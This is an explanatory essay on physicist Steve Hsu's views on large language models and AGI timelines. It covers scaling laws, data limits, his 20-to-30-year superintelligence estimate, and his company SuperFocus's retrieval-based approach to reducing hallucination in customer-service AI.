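# Steve Hsu on AGI timelines and large language models

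## Who Steve Hsu is and how he reacted to language models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Steve Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who has written and talked about artificial intelligence since at least 2016. He studied at Caltech and Berkeley, was a Junior Fellow at Harvard, taught at Yale and the University of Oregon, and served for a time as Michigan State's senior vice president for research and innovation. The companies he has started include SafeWeb, Genomic Prediction (which sells genetic tests for embryos), Othram and, since 2023, SuperFocus, which builds products on top of language models. He is an outsider to AI with a lot of mathematical training, and since about 2022 he has also had a commercial stake in it.

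Most of what he has said on the subject is in his podcast, Manifold. He began it in 2019 with Corey Washington, who has a background in linguistics, philosophy of language and neuroscience and had been his friend for almost thirty years, according to Hsu (2019). Hsu later carried on alone, and TuneIn's *Manifold* page lists episodes as recent as May 2026. The show has no connection with the prediction market company Manifold Markets, though one of the company's founders has been a guest. Hsu also kept a blog, Information Processing, on Google's Blogspot. On 12 May 2024 he announced in *Information Processing (this blog) has moved to Substack!* that he would post only on Substack from then on. The old posts are useful because some predate every model discussed here.

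### How Hsu explains a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a web of adjustable numerical connections, that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hsu gave his plainest account of this training in *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, a solo episode from 2 February 2023. Developers show the network N words of human writing, have it guess word N+1, and adjust the connections so that its guesses improve. They repeat this over roughly all the English text on the internet. Hsu argued that to get good at this, the network has to encode facts and relations between concepts, because those make one next word more likely than another.

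Researchers call this stage pre-training. Hsu put the cost of computing alone at tens of millions of dollars for a large model in early 2023. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used answers written by people and people's ratings of answers. Developers have since added training on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and code.

Hsu says the network builds a space of concepts inside itself. Each concept is a point with a long list of coordinates, and points with related meanings lie close together. Directions also carry meaning. Subtracting the point for "queen" from the point for "king" gives almost the same arrow as the one from "woman" to "man". In his account, a language model maps ordinary language into this space and back out.

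He had held this picture for years. In *Towards geometry of thought*, Hsu (2016) guessed that the space has only about 1,000 dimensions and predicted that it would let machines "improve dramatically" at processing language. By 2023 he had raised his estimate. He reasoned that because a child can start on a newspaper after learning a thousand or a few thousand Chinese characters, human thought must use a few thousand primitive concepts, perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 for a highly educated person. He said the models work in roughly 10,000 dimensions, which leaves room for esoteric ideas like DNA recombination.

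The part about directions holds up well. *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li, Michaud and colleagues, reports finding parallelograms like man-woman-king-queen in language models. Removing irrelevant directions, such as word length, made the parallelograms much cleaner.

Hsu's argument about counting dimensions does not hold up, because he treats the number of primitive concepts as the number of dimensions, as though each concept had its own axis. If "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" each had their own axis, the arrow from queen to king would be perpendicular to the arrow from woman to man, and his best example would fail. The example works because words share directions, which means the number of dimensions is not the number of concepts. A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. AI Prospects'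 *LLMs and Beyond* gives the example of Meta's Llama models, whose 4,096 dimensions have room for more distinguishable concepts than the brain has synapses.

At Hsu's 2023 lecture to physicists at Oxford, a listener asked whether the 10,000 might be an artefact of sentence length in the training text. Hsu replied that he believed the models were uncovering the geometry of human thought. The Llama figure suggests instead that the width of the space is largely a design choice. Little in his later forecasts depends on the number.

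He was more careful in the same lecture about word order. If a sentence's meaning were just the sum of its word vectors, shuffling the words wouldn't change it, because A + B + C equals B + C + A. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use, deals with this through a mechanism called attention. For two words in a passage with vectors x_i and x_j, the network multiplies the first vector by a matrix Q and the second by a matrix K, then computes a score, the inner product (Qx_i)·(Kx_j). A high score means that word j matters a lot to the meaning of word i. The network then multiplies the vectors by a third matrix, V, and mixes them into word i's vector in proportion to the scores. Training sets the entries of all three matrices. Hsu tentatively used "big cat" as an illustration: one matrix might detect references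 to size, and another the kind of object that has the size. A model like GPT-3 makes about a hundred such comparisons in each of about a hundred layers. When pressed on why this arrangement works, Hsu said it was a mystery to him too.

Attention also means that a word has no single fixed point, which is the second weakness in the picture of words as points. *The Geometry of Language [Part 1]* (2026) contrasts "photosynthesis", whose vector should hardly change from one sentence to the next, with "bank", whose vector should change a lot depending on the words around it. The picture describes how text enters the network, but the points move in later layers.

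### GPT-2, and a forecast of 50 to 100 years

Hsu's first long discussion of language models on the podcast was on 8 August 2019, when he and Washington interviewed John Schulman, who co-led reinforcement learning research at OpenAI. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion connections and could continue a passage in the style of its opening. Hsu compared its output, after a human had discarded the garbage, to fan fiction by a bad imitator of Tolkien. He was less interested in the prose than in the fact that the model had learned, without being told, that Elves fight Orcs and that Orcs have axes and swords.

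Hsu remembered a project, possibly at MIT, whose staff typed in facts such as "trees have leaves" to try to give a machine common sense. The project petered out, but GPT-2 seemed to have picked up some of the same knowledge from predicting words. Hsu asked Washington whether, with "no revisionist thinking", he would have bet against the method beforehand. Washington said there was "no way in hell" he would have expected it to work. Hsu did not say how he would have bet himself.

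He then made an argument for scaling that still seems sound. Large networks can represent almost any function, and they can also be trained. Training is like a marble rolling down a landscape whose height is the prediction error. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers worried that the marble would get stuck in a small valley far above the lowest point. But a valley has to curve upwards in every direction at once, which almost never happens when there are billions of directions. Hsu therefore saw no theoretical reason why going from 1.5 billion connections to a trillion, with more text to match, would not produce still better results.

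Physicists at Oxford later objected that glasses, which are physical systems that also move toward lower energy, do get stuck. Hsu granted that the mathematics was not rigorous and relied instead on experience, since training sometimes slows down but has not been seen to stop for good. That seems the right basis for his argument. But the argument only gives a reason to think training won't get stuck. It doesn't give a rate of progress, and it assumes a supply of text that Hsu, by 2023, no longer expected to grow tenfold again.

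Perhaps that is why the optimism did not shorten his timeline for AGI. In a prepared passage that he read to Schulman for his reaction, Hsu predicted that AGI would arrive "maybe in the next 50, 100 years". He had earlier cited the same range as the typical answer in surveys of AI researchers, so he was roughly repeating the consensus. Schulman thought the median guess inside OpenAI was shorter than 50 years.

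Hsu used AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a machine that can learn and reason as generally as people do, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognises faces. Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI clearly more capable than people. Both differ from superhuman ability at a single task, which machines achieved at Go years ago. At Oxford Hsu was "pretty confident" that existing data and computing power would easily produce superhuman ability in almost any narrow domain, and he expected a more general version later, without saying when. His 2019 estimate of 50 to 100 years was for AGI, while his 2024 estimate of 20 to 30 years was for superintelligence, so his view moved further than the difference between the two estimates.

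### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

How Hsu reacted to GPT-3 at the time is unclear. OpenAI announced the model in May 2020 with *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), which reported that scale had made it much better at picking up a new task from a few examples. This was close to what his argument of the year before implied. Web searches turn up no post or episode of his about GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022, though he may well have commented somewhere. If he didn't, he was not alone. Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis* that a model 117 times the size of GPT-2 met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". By 2022, Hsu was working with such models, and he spent much of that year on ways to stop them making things up.

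OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in the February 2023 episode Hsu called it, without hedging, an inflection point. He said it felt like the arrival of the internet and, later, of the smartphone. As evidence of adoption, he cited from memory one survey in which 30% of professionals had already used it and another in which something like 80% of high school students had at least tried it. He also pointed to programmers using GitHub's Copilot, who could describe an algorithm in English and get back code that was usable or nearly so. Hsu judged that this had already changed many developers' work substantially, and he thought ChatGPT would do the same for people who work with words. He expected students to be doing their homework very differently within six months to a year.

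Hsu thought the big models had a good chance of becoming a commodity, with several suppliers competing on price and quality. He expected much of the advantage to pass to firms building applications on top of the models, because those firms would collect the feedback from users. By his account, the conventional view among venture capitalists was that a dozen or so rich companies would dominate. He was launching an application firm himself at the time, which is a reason for some caution about his forecast for such firms. His forecast that models would become a commodity looked good by early 2025, when he was reading a detailed paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1.

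Two weeks after the ChatGPT episode, Hsu (2023) discussed the contest between Microsoft and Google in *Bing vs. Bard, US-China STEM Competition, and Embryo Screening*. He had already predicted that chatbots would change how people search and so threaten Google's main business. He also covered hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently, which he regarded as their major problem.

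### What he had not foreseen

On 13 March 2025 Hsu interviewed Misha Laskin, another physicist turned AI researcher, who had worked on Google's Gemini and now ran the startup Reflection AI. Hsu again brought up the project of typing in true sentences, and he answered the question he had asked Washington in 2019. He said it was "just shocking" that next-word prediction would produce a model of the human world, and "a priori I had no idea that was gonna happen".

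This admission shouldn't count for much against his judgement. Schulman had told him in 2019 that GPT-2 surprised probably everyone, including the people at OpenAI, and Hsu saw what mattered about it within months. But the admission does suggest a limit to what his theory can predict. In 2016 he already had the space of concepts and correctly inferred from it that machines would get much better at language, though he did not infer that a network would pick up common sense by guessing words. The geometry of that space helped him explain the result after he had seen it.

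So when Hsu argues from general principles that some ability is near or far, his estimate should have wide error bars. They should probably extend further toward earlier dates, because the one big miss he acknowledges was expecting too little, though a single miss is weak evidence of a bias. Arguments that start from something measurable, such as how much text exists, deserve more trust.

A smaller example from the same conversation concerns reasoning models, which were then a few months old and work through a problem at length before answering. Hsu thought the extra training used to make them changed a model's behaviour without making the underlying model much stronger. Laskin agreed about breadth of knowledge but disagreed about depth. In mathematics and code, where software can check an answer, the model tries many approaches and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The model learns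 to repeat approaches it first found by luck, and so can do things it could not do before.

Hsu then pointed to a graph in DeepSeek's paper in which performance seemed to level off as training went on. Laskin replied that such curves tend to be logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in training yielding about the same gain. A curve like that always seems to flatten on an ordinary axis, even while it keeps rising. He added that it keeps rising only if the checking is reliable and the model tries sensible strategies.

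Hsu also mentioned hearing Laskin say elsewhere that AGI was about three years off. Hsu's own experience was more sobering. He and other physicists had found reasoning models good at locating and summarising the literature, but on a research problem the models tended to repeat the consensus, and they made the same mistake again after he had pointed it out, where a graduate student would have taken the correction. Laskin had tried and failed to get one to reproduce the hardest step of his doctoral thesis. He suggested they look again in two years, and guessed that physics and mathematics might change first. Before the two years were up, Hsu recorded a whole episode on doing theoretical physics with these models.

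## Why Hsu expected scaling to slow, and his 2024 estimate of 20 to 30 years

In 2019 Hsu saw no reason why a network hundreds of times larger than GPT-2, trained on proportionally more text, should stop improving. By February 2023 he doubted that there was enough text. In his ChatGPT episode he expected models to grow from a hundred billion connections to a trillion, and spending to grow about as fast, but he ruled out "another 10x" in good text written by people. He proposed using human feedback instead, since it would continue as long as people used the models.

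Hsu put the limit too early. Meta trained its first Llama model, released that same month, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It trained Llama 3, released 14 months later, on 15 trillion, which it says all came from public sources. The quality of the added text is debatable, but this looks like the tenfold rise that Hsu had ruled out.

Despite his doubts about text, Hsu was not pessimistic about where AI was heading. In his May 2023 Oxford lecture, *Artificial Intelligence & Large Language Models*, he told physicists that people could now build machines "probably good enough to learn almost everything that's learnable about our universe" (Hsu, 2023). This claim is about what is possible and gives no date for when a machine will have done that learning.

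He did give dates soon afterwards, in a conversation with three engineers from his company SuperFocus. Hsu distinguished between AGI as ordinary people perceive it and what he called true AGI. Engineers would build the first kind by connecting the next language model or so to a memory and a simple planning program. He thought this would happen within five years, by about 2028. True AGI would be a single huge network that learned all of these functions together. That would take a breakthrough at least as big as the transformer. He said this breakthrough "could be easily 10, 20 years" away, but admitted that he was speculating.

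One of the engineers, Ryan, doubted that the distinction would last. He expected even true AGI to consist of separate modules. If Ryan is right, AGI may not need the breakthrough Hsu was waiting for, and the estimate of 10 or 20 years applies only to one particular design.

### What the scaling laws say about text

How much a shortage of text matters depends on how much a model gains from having more of it. The standard early measurements are in a paper that Hsu linked in the notes to his main episode on the subject. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion connections on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They then measured the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. When text was the only thing in short supply, the loss L depended on the number of tokens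 D like this:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

Here D_c is a constant. Multiplying D by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80, so ten times the text cuts the loss by about 20 percent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 20 percent again, to about 65 percent of the original. Each gain takes ten times as much text as the one before. Model size follows the same pattern with an exponent of 0.076, so ten times as many connections cut the loss by about 16 percent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends breaking down at the upper end, but noted that the curves must flatten eventually.

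They also concluded that most additional computing power should go into making models bigger. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this recipe with the building of very large models such as GPT-3. If the recipe were right, the supply of text would hardly limit developers.

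*Training compute-optimal large language models*, a 2022 DeepMind paper, revised this recipe, reporting that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat its earlier model Gopher, which used about the same computing power but had four times the connections and less than a quarter of the text. Under the revised recipe, a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for ten times the text, which makes Hsu's worry much more serious than it is under the recipe in the paper he linked. Neither recipe should be taken as exact. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, is largely about what can go wrong in fitting them.

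The 2020 paper also makes it possible to estimate what happens when the text runs out. Its combined formula is roughly

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^0.74 + D_c / D]^0.095

where N is the number of connections. Suppose that model size and text are holding a model back equally, so that the two terms in the bracket are the same size. If a developer makes the model ten times larger and adds text in step, the loss falls by about 15 percent. If the developer makes it ten times larger and keeps the same text, the loss falls by about 5 percent. Even an infinitely large model would gain only about 6 percent, because the second term stays where it is.

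So if progress slowed because text ran out, the scaling law would not have failed. It predicts exactly that.

### The forecast for GPT-5

By the summer of 2024, whether scaling would continue had become a pressing question, because companies were spending on the assumption that the next generation of models would be as big an improvement as the last. Hsu had spent part of the spring and early summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, talking to people at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 July, in *AI Global Odyssey* (Hsu, 2024), a conversation with an old friend called Jim, he described a flat-out race and close to "maximal uncertainty" about whether models would stay on the scaling curve.

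In this episode, Hsu said that a longtime Google researcher, whom he did not name, saw a 70 percent chance that the step from GPT-4 to the next generation, expected in 2025, would bring less improvement than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hsu said his own views were roughly the same, but he gave a lower, vaguer estimate of "at least a 50 percent chance" of "a little bit" of a slowdown. He had met nobody who was 95 percent confident that scaling would continue.

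Hsu thought data was the most plausible bottleneck. Training sets already contained several trillion tokens, and developers had used the web, the digitised books and much of the scholarly literature. Companies like Meta and Google also had everything people had typed into Facebook or a search box, but he expected that text to be of lower quality. He did not expect money, energy or computing power to be the obstacle, and he thought the existing architecture could keep improving.

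The other way to get more text is to have models write it. Hsu suspected that such synthetic data "just is not as good", though he didn't explain why. A reasonable argument for his view is that a model can only write from what it has learned, so its text mostly rearranges information from the training set. His suspicion seems better founded for essays than for mathematics and code, where software can pick out the attempts that succeed, as in the training that Laskin described to Hsu in 2025.

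### Why a better design might take decades

Hsu drew on an argument from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, to explain why superintelligence could be decades away, since a slightly disappointing GPT-5 would not be enough to show that. LeCun holds that models which produce text one token at a time will not lead to superhuman intelligence, a position also covered in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Hsu thought people misread this as hostility to language models. On his charitable reading, LeCun regards them as a great achievement that supplies the language centre of a brain, with other parts still missing.

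Hsu said that language models lacked long-term goals, planning and memory. He was confident that he could add these with ordinary software built around a model one or two generations better than GPT-4, and that the result would look like AGI from the outside. But he thought that putting them all inside one trainable network would require new architectures, and nobody knew which ones. Because AI is an empirical field, researchers would have to try many candidates, and a serious trial of each might need a training run costing a billion dollars. For these reasons, he could tell "stories where it takes another 20, 30 years, no problem".

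Jim suggested instead that the transformer could stay and the training method might be wasteful, since a baby learns from far less data than a language model. Hsu disagreed, saying that theorems show gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's connections, is close to optimal in a certain limit. He therefore expected any radical gain in learning speed to come from a better architecture. He also pointed out that a machine could learn much less efficiently than a brain and still become superhuman if it had enough data and computing power.

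Hsu attributed the slowdown to a shortage of data and the distance to AGI to architecture. These explanations are mostly consistent, because the slowdown is in how much the next model gains from a bigger training run, while AGI requires abilities that Hsu thought no such run would produce. The two problems are also related, since an architecture that learned from less text would ease the data shortage.

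Hsu's own alternative weakens the case for his estimate. If engineers can add memory and planning from outside, they may not need to build a single network containing everything before they can build machines that outperform people. His argument supports a long wait for that network, but it gives much less support to his estimate, which was about machines that outperform people.

### What "20 to 30 years" meant

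When Jim asked whether he was putting it at around 20 to 30 years, Hsu answered that "most of my probability distribution would be in 20 to 30 years", by which time we would have superintelligences. This could mean that superintelligence will probably arrive by 2044 or 2054 at the latest, or that it will probably arrive between those years and not before. Superintelligence in 2032 would be consistent with the first reading but a clear miss on the second.

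The wording of Jim's question and the story Hsu had just told about slow experiments both favour the later dates. Hsu also called recursive self-improvement in the next few years "kind of implausible", but that remark doesn't cover anything later.

The rest of the conversation fits "within" better. A moment later he said that "one way or the other" there would probably be something like superintelligence in 20 or 30 years, which sounds like a deadline. Near the end he described 20 to 30 years as a "slow scenario". He also had "very, very high conviction" that in the next 10 or 20 years people would build AI "vastly superior to humans in all sorts of non trivial ways", even if it lacked a self or a will of its own. He could hardly believe that and also think superintelligence unlikely before 2044, unless he took the word to mean much more than vast superiority in many areas.

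Hsu's estimate of 20 to 30 years is best read as an outer bound that he was fairly sure of, though he said little about how the probability is distributed within it. The estimate is also loosely tied to his forecast for GPT-5. He put the chance that scaling would stay on course for at least another model generation at up to 50 percent, and he acknowledged that if it continued for several orders of magnitude, the extrapolated test scores would be superhuman in nearly every respect.

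Eight weeks later, Hsu (2024) returned to these questions in *Letter from Reykjavik*. He spent about eleven minutes on very large training runs, then discussed synthetic data and whether the transformer is enough for AGI.

### His reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner

The July episode's subtitle, *REAL Situational Awareness*, was a dig at *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. In the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he based that date on continued scaling and "unhobbling", his word for removing whatever keeps a model from using what it already knows, for example by giving it tools or time to reason. In Hsu's summary of the scenario, each training run costs ten times as much as the last until only governments can pay, and the United States and China race each other to superintelligence.

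Hsu objected to Aschenbrenner's tone but did not say the scenario was impossible. He recalled that Aschenbrenner had admitted under questioning that it was only about 20 percent likely, yet talked as though he were certain. Hsu said a physicist giving a talk would not sound like that without being 95 percent sure. His complaint about tone is fair, but even a 20 percent chance of such an outcome within a few years would be very important, and Hsu did not give his own probability.

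His more substantial objections were about governments. He saw no sign that the US or Chinese government would commit anything like one percent of GDP to AI, and he thought a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project was unlikely within a year or two. He conceded that a government might nationalise the AI companies if GPT-5 or GPT-6 were amazing enough.

He also thought Aschenbrenner had assumed without much study that China would fall far behind. Hsu judged Huawei's Ascend 910B chip to be only a little worse than Nvidia's A100. He also cited the strong test scores of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but warned that test questions may have leaked into its training data. The chip comparison somewhat overstated Huawei's position, since Nvidia had introduced the A100 in 2020 and was already selling its successor.

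Hsu did not discuss unhobbling, which is a real gap because his own plan to add memory and planning to an existing model is a version of it. He and Aschenbrenner agreed that a model could become far more capable without a new architecture, but disagreed about how soon. Hsu supported his longer timeline with doubts about the supply of text and an analogy with the early internet, when investors bid prices up years before companies like Amazon made much money.

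### How the forecast compares with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the year Hsu had expected. Whether progress had slowed by then depends on the measure. Lang complains in *Leon Lang's Shortform* that people use "scaling breaks down" for very different claims: that the loss stops following the predicted line, that the loss keeps falling but the model gets no better at useful tasks, or that it does improve at them but too slowly to be worth the money. Hsu's claim was about how much a model improves for a given increase in its size, training text and computing power.

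Looking only at ability and not at inputs, there was little sign of a slowdown. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Its estimates were about nine seconds for a GPT-3 model, a little over five minutes for GPT-4, and about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 when tested on release. The length grew roughly 35-fold over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and roughly 25-fold over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is about the same pace. The nine-second figure is shaky because it comes from very short tasks, but the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was clearly large.

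However, GPT-5 was not simply a larger GPT-4. Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, data and algorithms in AI, estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. Epoch AI's director explained the group's methods in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024).

GPT-4.5 is the better test of Hsu's prediction, because OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pre-training. It improved on its predecessor, but in OpenAI's own results it scored about 37 percent on competition mathematics, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored about 87 percent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knew it would end because "we have but one internet". So Hsu was probably right that scaling up pre-training would start to disappoint, and that limited data would be one of the reasons.

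Hsu was wrong if he meant that the models themselves would improve more slowly. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, ten weeks after the episode. Such models learn from their own checked attempts, so developers could use synthetic data in mathematics and code without depending on the supply of human text or replacing the transformer. Hsu had treated a better architecture as the main way forward if scaling slowed, and he underrated how much new training methods could improve models built on the existing one.

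It is also unclear whether the slowdown in pre-training lasted. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, said that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals was describing his own product, but his remark is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which progress stopped because the text ran out.

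Hsu's 2023 idea that people would supply the new data has held up, though he expected it to come from ordinary users. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* reports that data companies now hire experts from many industries to write training tasks. It also quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who thinks existing algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough of the right data, even if algorithmic progress stopped. If Douglas is right, the shortage Hsu identified is real, but companies can fix it by paying for more data.

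Researchers still disagree about architecture, and some respected ones share Hsu's doubts. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that some researchers have left leading AI companies to look for alternatives to today's language models. Some of them think the problem is the models' structure, and others think it is how developers train them, which is close to the disagreement between Hsu and Jim.

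## SuperFocus and the idea of a language model with an attached memory

Hsu's belief that ordinary software can make up for what a language model lacks comes partly from his own company, SuperFocus. It grew out of his co-founder's plan to build an AI tutor. The co-founder had worked on education and innovation policy in the Obama White House. The two agreed that they first had to deal with hallucination, the tendency of models to fluently state things that are false or have no source.

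### Why models hallucinate

In his February 2023 episode on ChatGPT, Hsu blamed the model's false statements on its training text. The internet contains many false claims, and a model absorbs them along with the true ones. At Oxford a few months later, he gave a better explanation. Training rewards a model for predicting a plausible next word, whether or not it is true. His example was a user asking ChatGPT what Einstein said about fools. It produced a real quotation and then added a few words about fools that Einstein never said. On this account, cleaning up the training text would not fix the problem, because a model trained only on true sentences could still combine them into a false one.

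Hsu told Grammens in *Steve Hsu*, a 2023 podcast interview, that he knew some of OpenAI's founders and had warned them about this. They told him to wait for GPT-4. When it came out, Hsu concluded from OpenAI's own tests that it was about 80 to 85 percent accurate. OpenAI had designed those questions to expose models' errors, so the everyday error rate was probably lower. But Hsu thought businesses needed at least 99 percent accuracy. A shop's customers will be angry if its AI invents the capacity of a drill battery even one time in twenty.

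### How the attached memory works

Hsu's solution uses the model for its command of language and takes the facts from an attached memory, a set of documents that the customer has chosen and regards as true. One of his illustrations is a phone user who asks whether a plan works in Italy and what it will cost. In the design he described at Oxford, that question would go through roughly these steps:

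1. Beforehand, the phone company supplies its plans, prices and call-centre manuals. Software cuts them into passages and gives each a position in a space of concepts.
2. A small language model splits the question into parts (does the plan cover Italy, and what does roaming cost?) and fetches the most relevant passages for each.
3. Ordinary code writes a prompt containing the question and the passages, with an instruction to use nothing else. A large model such as GPT-4 drafts an answer.
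4. Another small model checks the draft against the documents. If the draft promises free calls and the passages mention only free data, the draft goes back for revision, several times if necessary.
5. The user gets the answer, or a message that the documents don't cover the question.

Hsu compared the large model to a brilliant *New Yorker* writer who sometimes works while high, and the small ones to the magazine's editor and fact-checker.

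Most of this is retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant text and putting it in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the term about two years before Hsu began working on hallucination. The final check and the readiness to refuse are the more distinctive parts of his design. Hsu also distinguished his design from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples from the customer's field. Fine-tuning can teach a model how people in a trade talk, but the model can still make up a price.

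SuperFocus had filed for patents, though Hsu told Grammens that software patents rarely decide which company wins. He thought the engineering was the real barrier to competitors. On a voice call, for example, the whole sequence, including converting speech to text and back, has to finish in about two seconds or the pause feels strange.

### The textbook test

SuperFocus tested the method on popular introductory textbooks in subjects such as psychology and biology. It loaded a book as the memory, asked the questions at the end of each chapter, and had a person compare each answer with the passages the system cited. Hsu described the results as "pretty close to a hundred percent" in February 2023 and "99% plus" at Oxford. The largest set of documents the company had tried was about 10,000 pages.

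The subtlest errors were plausible additions. The psychology textbook said little about Jung and Freud except that Jung was Freud's disciple and that they later broke with each other. Language models are also trained on novels and plays about the two men, and without constraints they embellish the story. Hsu said his system suppressed details that weren't in the book, even true ones.

Hsu did not say how many questions the company asked or how often the system declined to answer, and he published no data. The number of questions matters because even after *n* correct answers with no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so the company would need around 300 flawless answers to support a claim of 99 percent accuracy. The refusal rate matters because a system that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. He also gave no comparison with a simpler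 system, such as GPT-4 with the same passages and no checker, so it is unclear how much the checker adds. Textbook questions are also fairly easy in one respect, since they are written to be answerable from the chapter, while customers often ask about things the manual leaves out.

In December 2023 Hsu wrote on his blog that attached memory "solves the hallucination problem". Later research on retrieval does not support a claim that strong. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve real legal documents. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, which was better than GPT-4 alone but far from 99 percent accuracy. Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, studied cases where the retrieved text doesn't contain enough to answer the question. Google's small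 model Gemma answered about 10 percent of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and about 66 percent wrongly with insufficient text, apparently because having some text made it more likely to guess.

Neither study tested SuperFocus, and Hsu reasonably pointed out in July 2024 that search companies have to deal with the whole internet, while an AI that supports one brand of television works in "a very finite universe". He had guessed earlier that customers ask no more than about a thousand different questions about a given phone. A company can write good answers to a thousand questions and test them all, so his figure is believable for a narrow product with well-prepared documents. Even then, the search can miss the right passage, the documents can be out of date, and the checker is itself a language model, so "reduces" would be a better word than "solves".

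### An AGI from the outside

SuperFocus was also Hsu's working example for his claim that a model with memory and planning attached could pass for AGI. In the interview KPMG's *Diving Deeper into AI* (2024), he acknowledged that a computer scientist or philosopher might refuse to call it AGI. He had in mind a phone assistant that could read its owner's email and calendar, answer questions and take simple actions, and he expected such an assistant within a few years. At Oxford he had called this kind of progress "combinatorial innovation", because engineers already roughly knew how to make the parts.

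Such an assistant could qualify as an AGI if judged by its behaviour, wherever its memory is stored. But the single network that Hsu regards as true AGI might get better at remembering and planning with more training, unlike an attached module, which can do only what its programmers designed it to do.

SuperFocus's results are only weak evidence that attaching modules will produce something general. The company makes its products reliable by confining them to a small set of documents, but an AGI has to handle questions nobody prepared for. The phone assistant Hsu predicted is a better test, and he was right about it, since by 2025 ChatGPT could search a user's Gmail and calendar. That did not settle whether AGI had arrived. Hsu forecast something that would "seem like" AGI, and people who agree on what a system does can still disagree about whether that forecast came true.

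### What he learned from selling it

Hsu went to Manila in December 2023 to demonstrate the product to companies that run call centres for foreign brands. He said the industry earned about $40 billion a year, or 8 percent of Philippine GDP. He compared AI to an earthquake in San Francisco that had sent a tsunami towards the Philippines, and he thought the wave was closer to 600 feet high than 6. The owners wanted to work with companies like his, but he said the workers didn't really know what was happening and could do little about it. He feared that many of them would be like horses after the invention of the car, unable to learn another trade as blacksmiths could.

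In 2024 Hsu demonstrated the system to Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre operators. Teleperformance then used it at the openings of three AI labs in Seoul, Tokyo and Shanghai, which were showrooms for large clients. Hsu did not say that any client had replaced staff as a result. SuperFocus' most ambitious project was an AI that could troubleshoot about 300 models of smart TV. Hsu told KPMG that it was much better than even a 90th-percentile human agent and that 90 percent of those jobs could now "more or less" be automated.

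Yet he had found almost no company using such an AI at scale without a human checking it. In July 2024 he called the economic impact of language models "de minimis" and said that a huge bubble, like the one in early internet companies, was developing in the Bay Area. His evidence included Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. The company was promoting an AI product called Einstein, but Hsu said its CEO had told investors to expect no material revenue from AI in the next quarter or two.

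Hsu was probably right about economic impact in mid-2024. His warning about prices was at best premature, since Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion then and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. The Salesforce example was also soon out of date. In September 2025 the same CEO said the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

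By April 2025, Hsu was claiming that AI agents could replace 80 to 90 percent of call-centre calls, as he told Azhar (2025) in *The difference between early and late AI adopters*. The share of the work replaced could be smaller, because some calls take longer than others. If eight calls in ten take five minutes each and the other two take 20 minutes each, an AI that handles the eight short ones does only half of the work. An automatically generated summary of the episode, with the same title (2025), adds that actual replacement was still minuscule and that managers whose expertise lies in running large human workforces have a reason to resist.

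### What has happened to call-centre jobs

Philippine outsourcing has kept growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts employment in the sector at about 1.9 million in 2025. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reports an industry group's figure of 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centres alone, up 4 percent, or roughly 65,000 jobs.

Teleperformance looks like another counterexample, but a weaker one. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the company had roughly 500,000 employees, up from 410,000 two years earlier. Most of that increase came from its 2023 purchase of a rival, Majorel, which had about 82,000 employees. A profile in Fortune (2025) still put the total at 500,000 that October.

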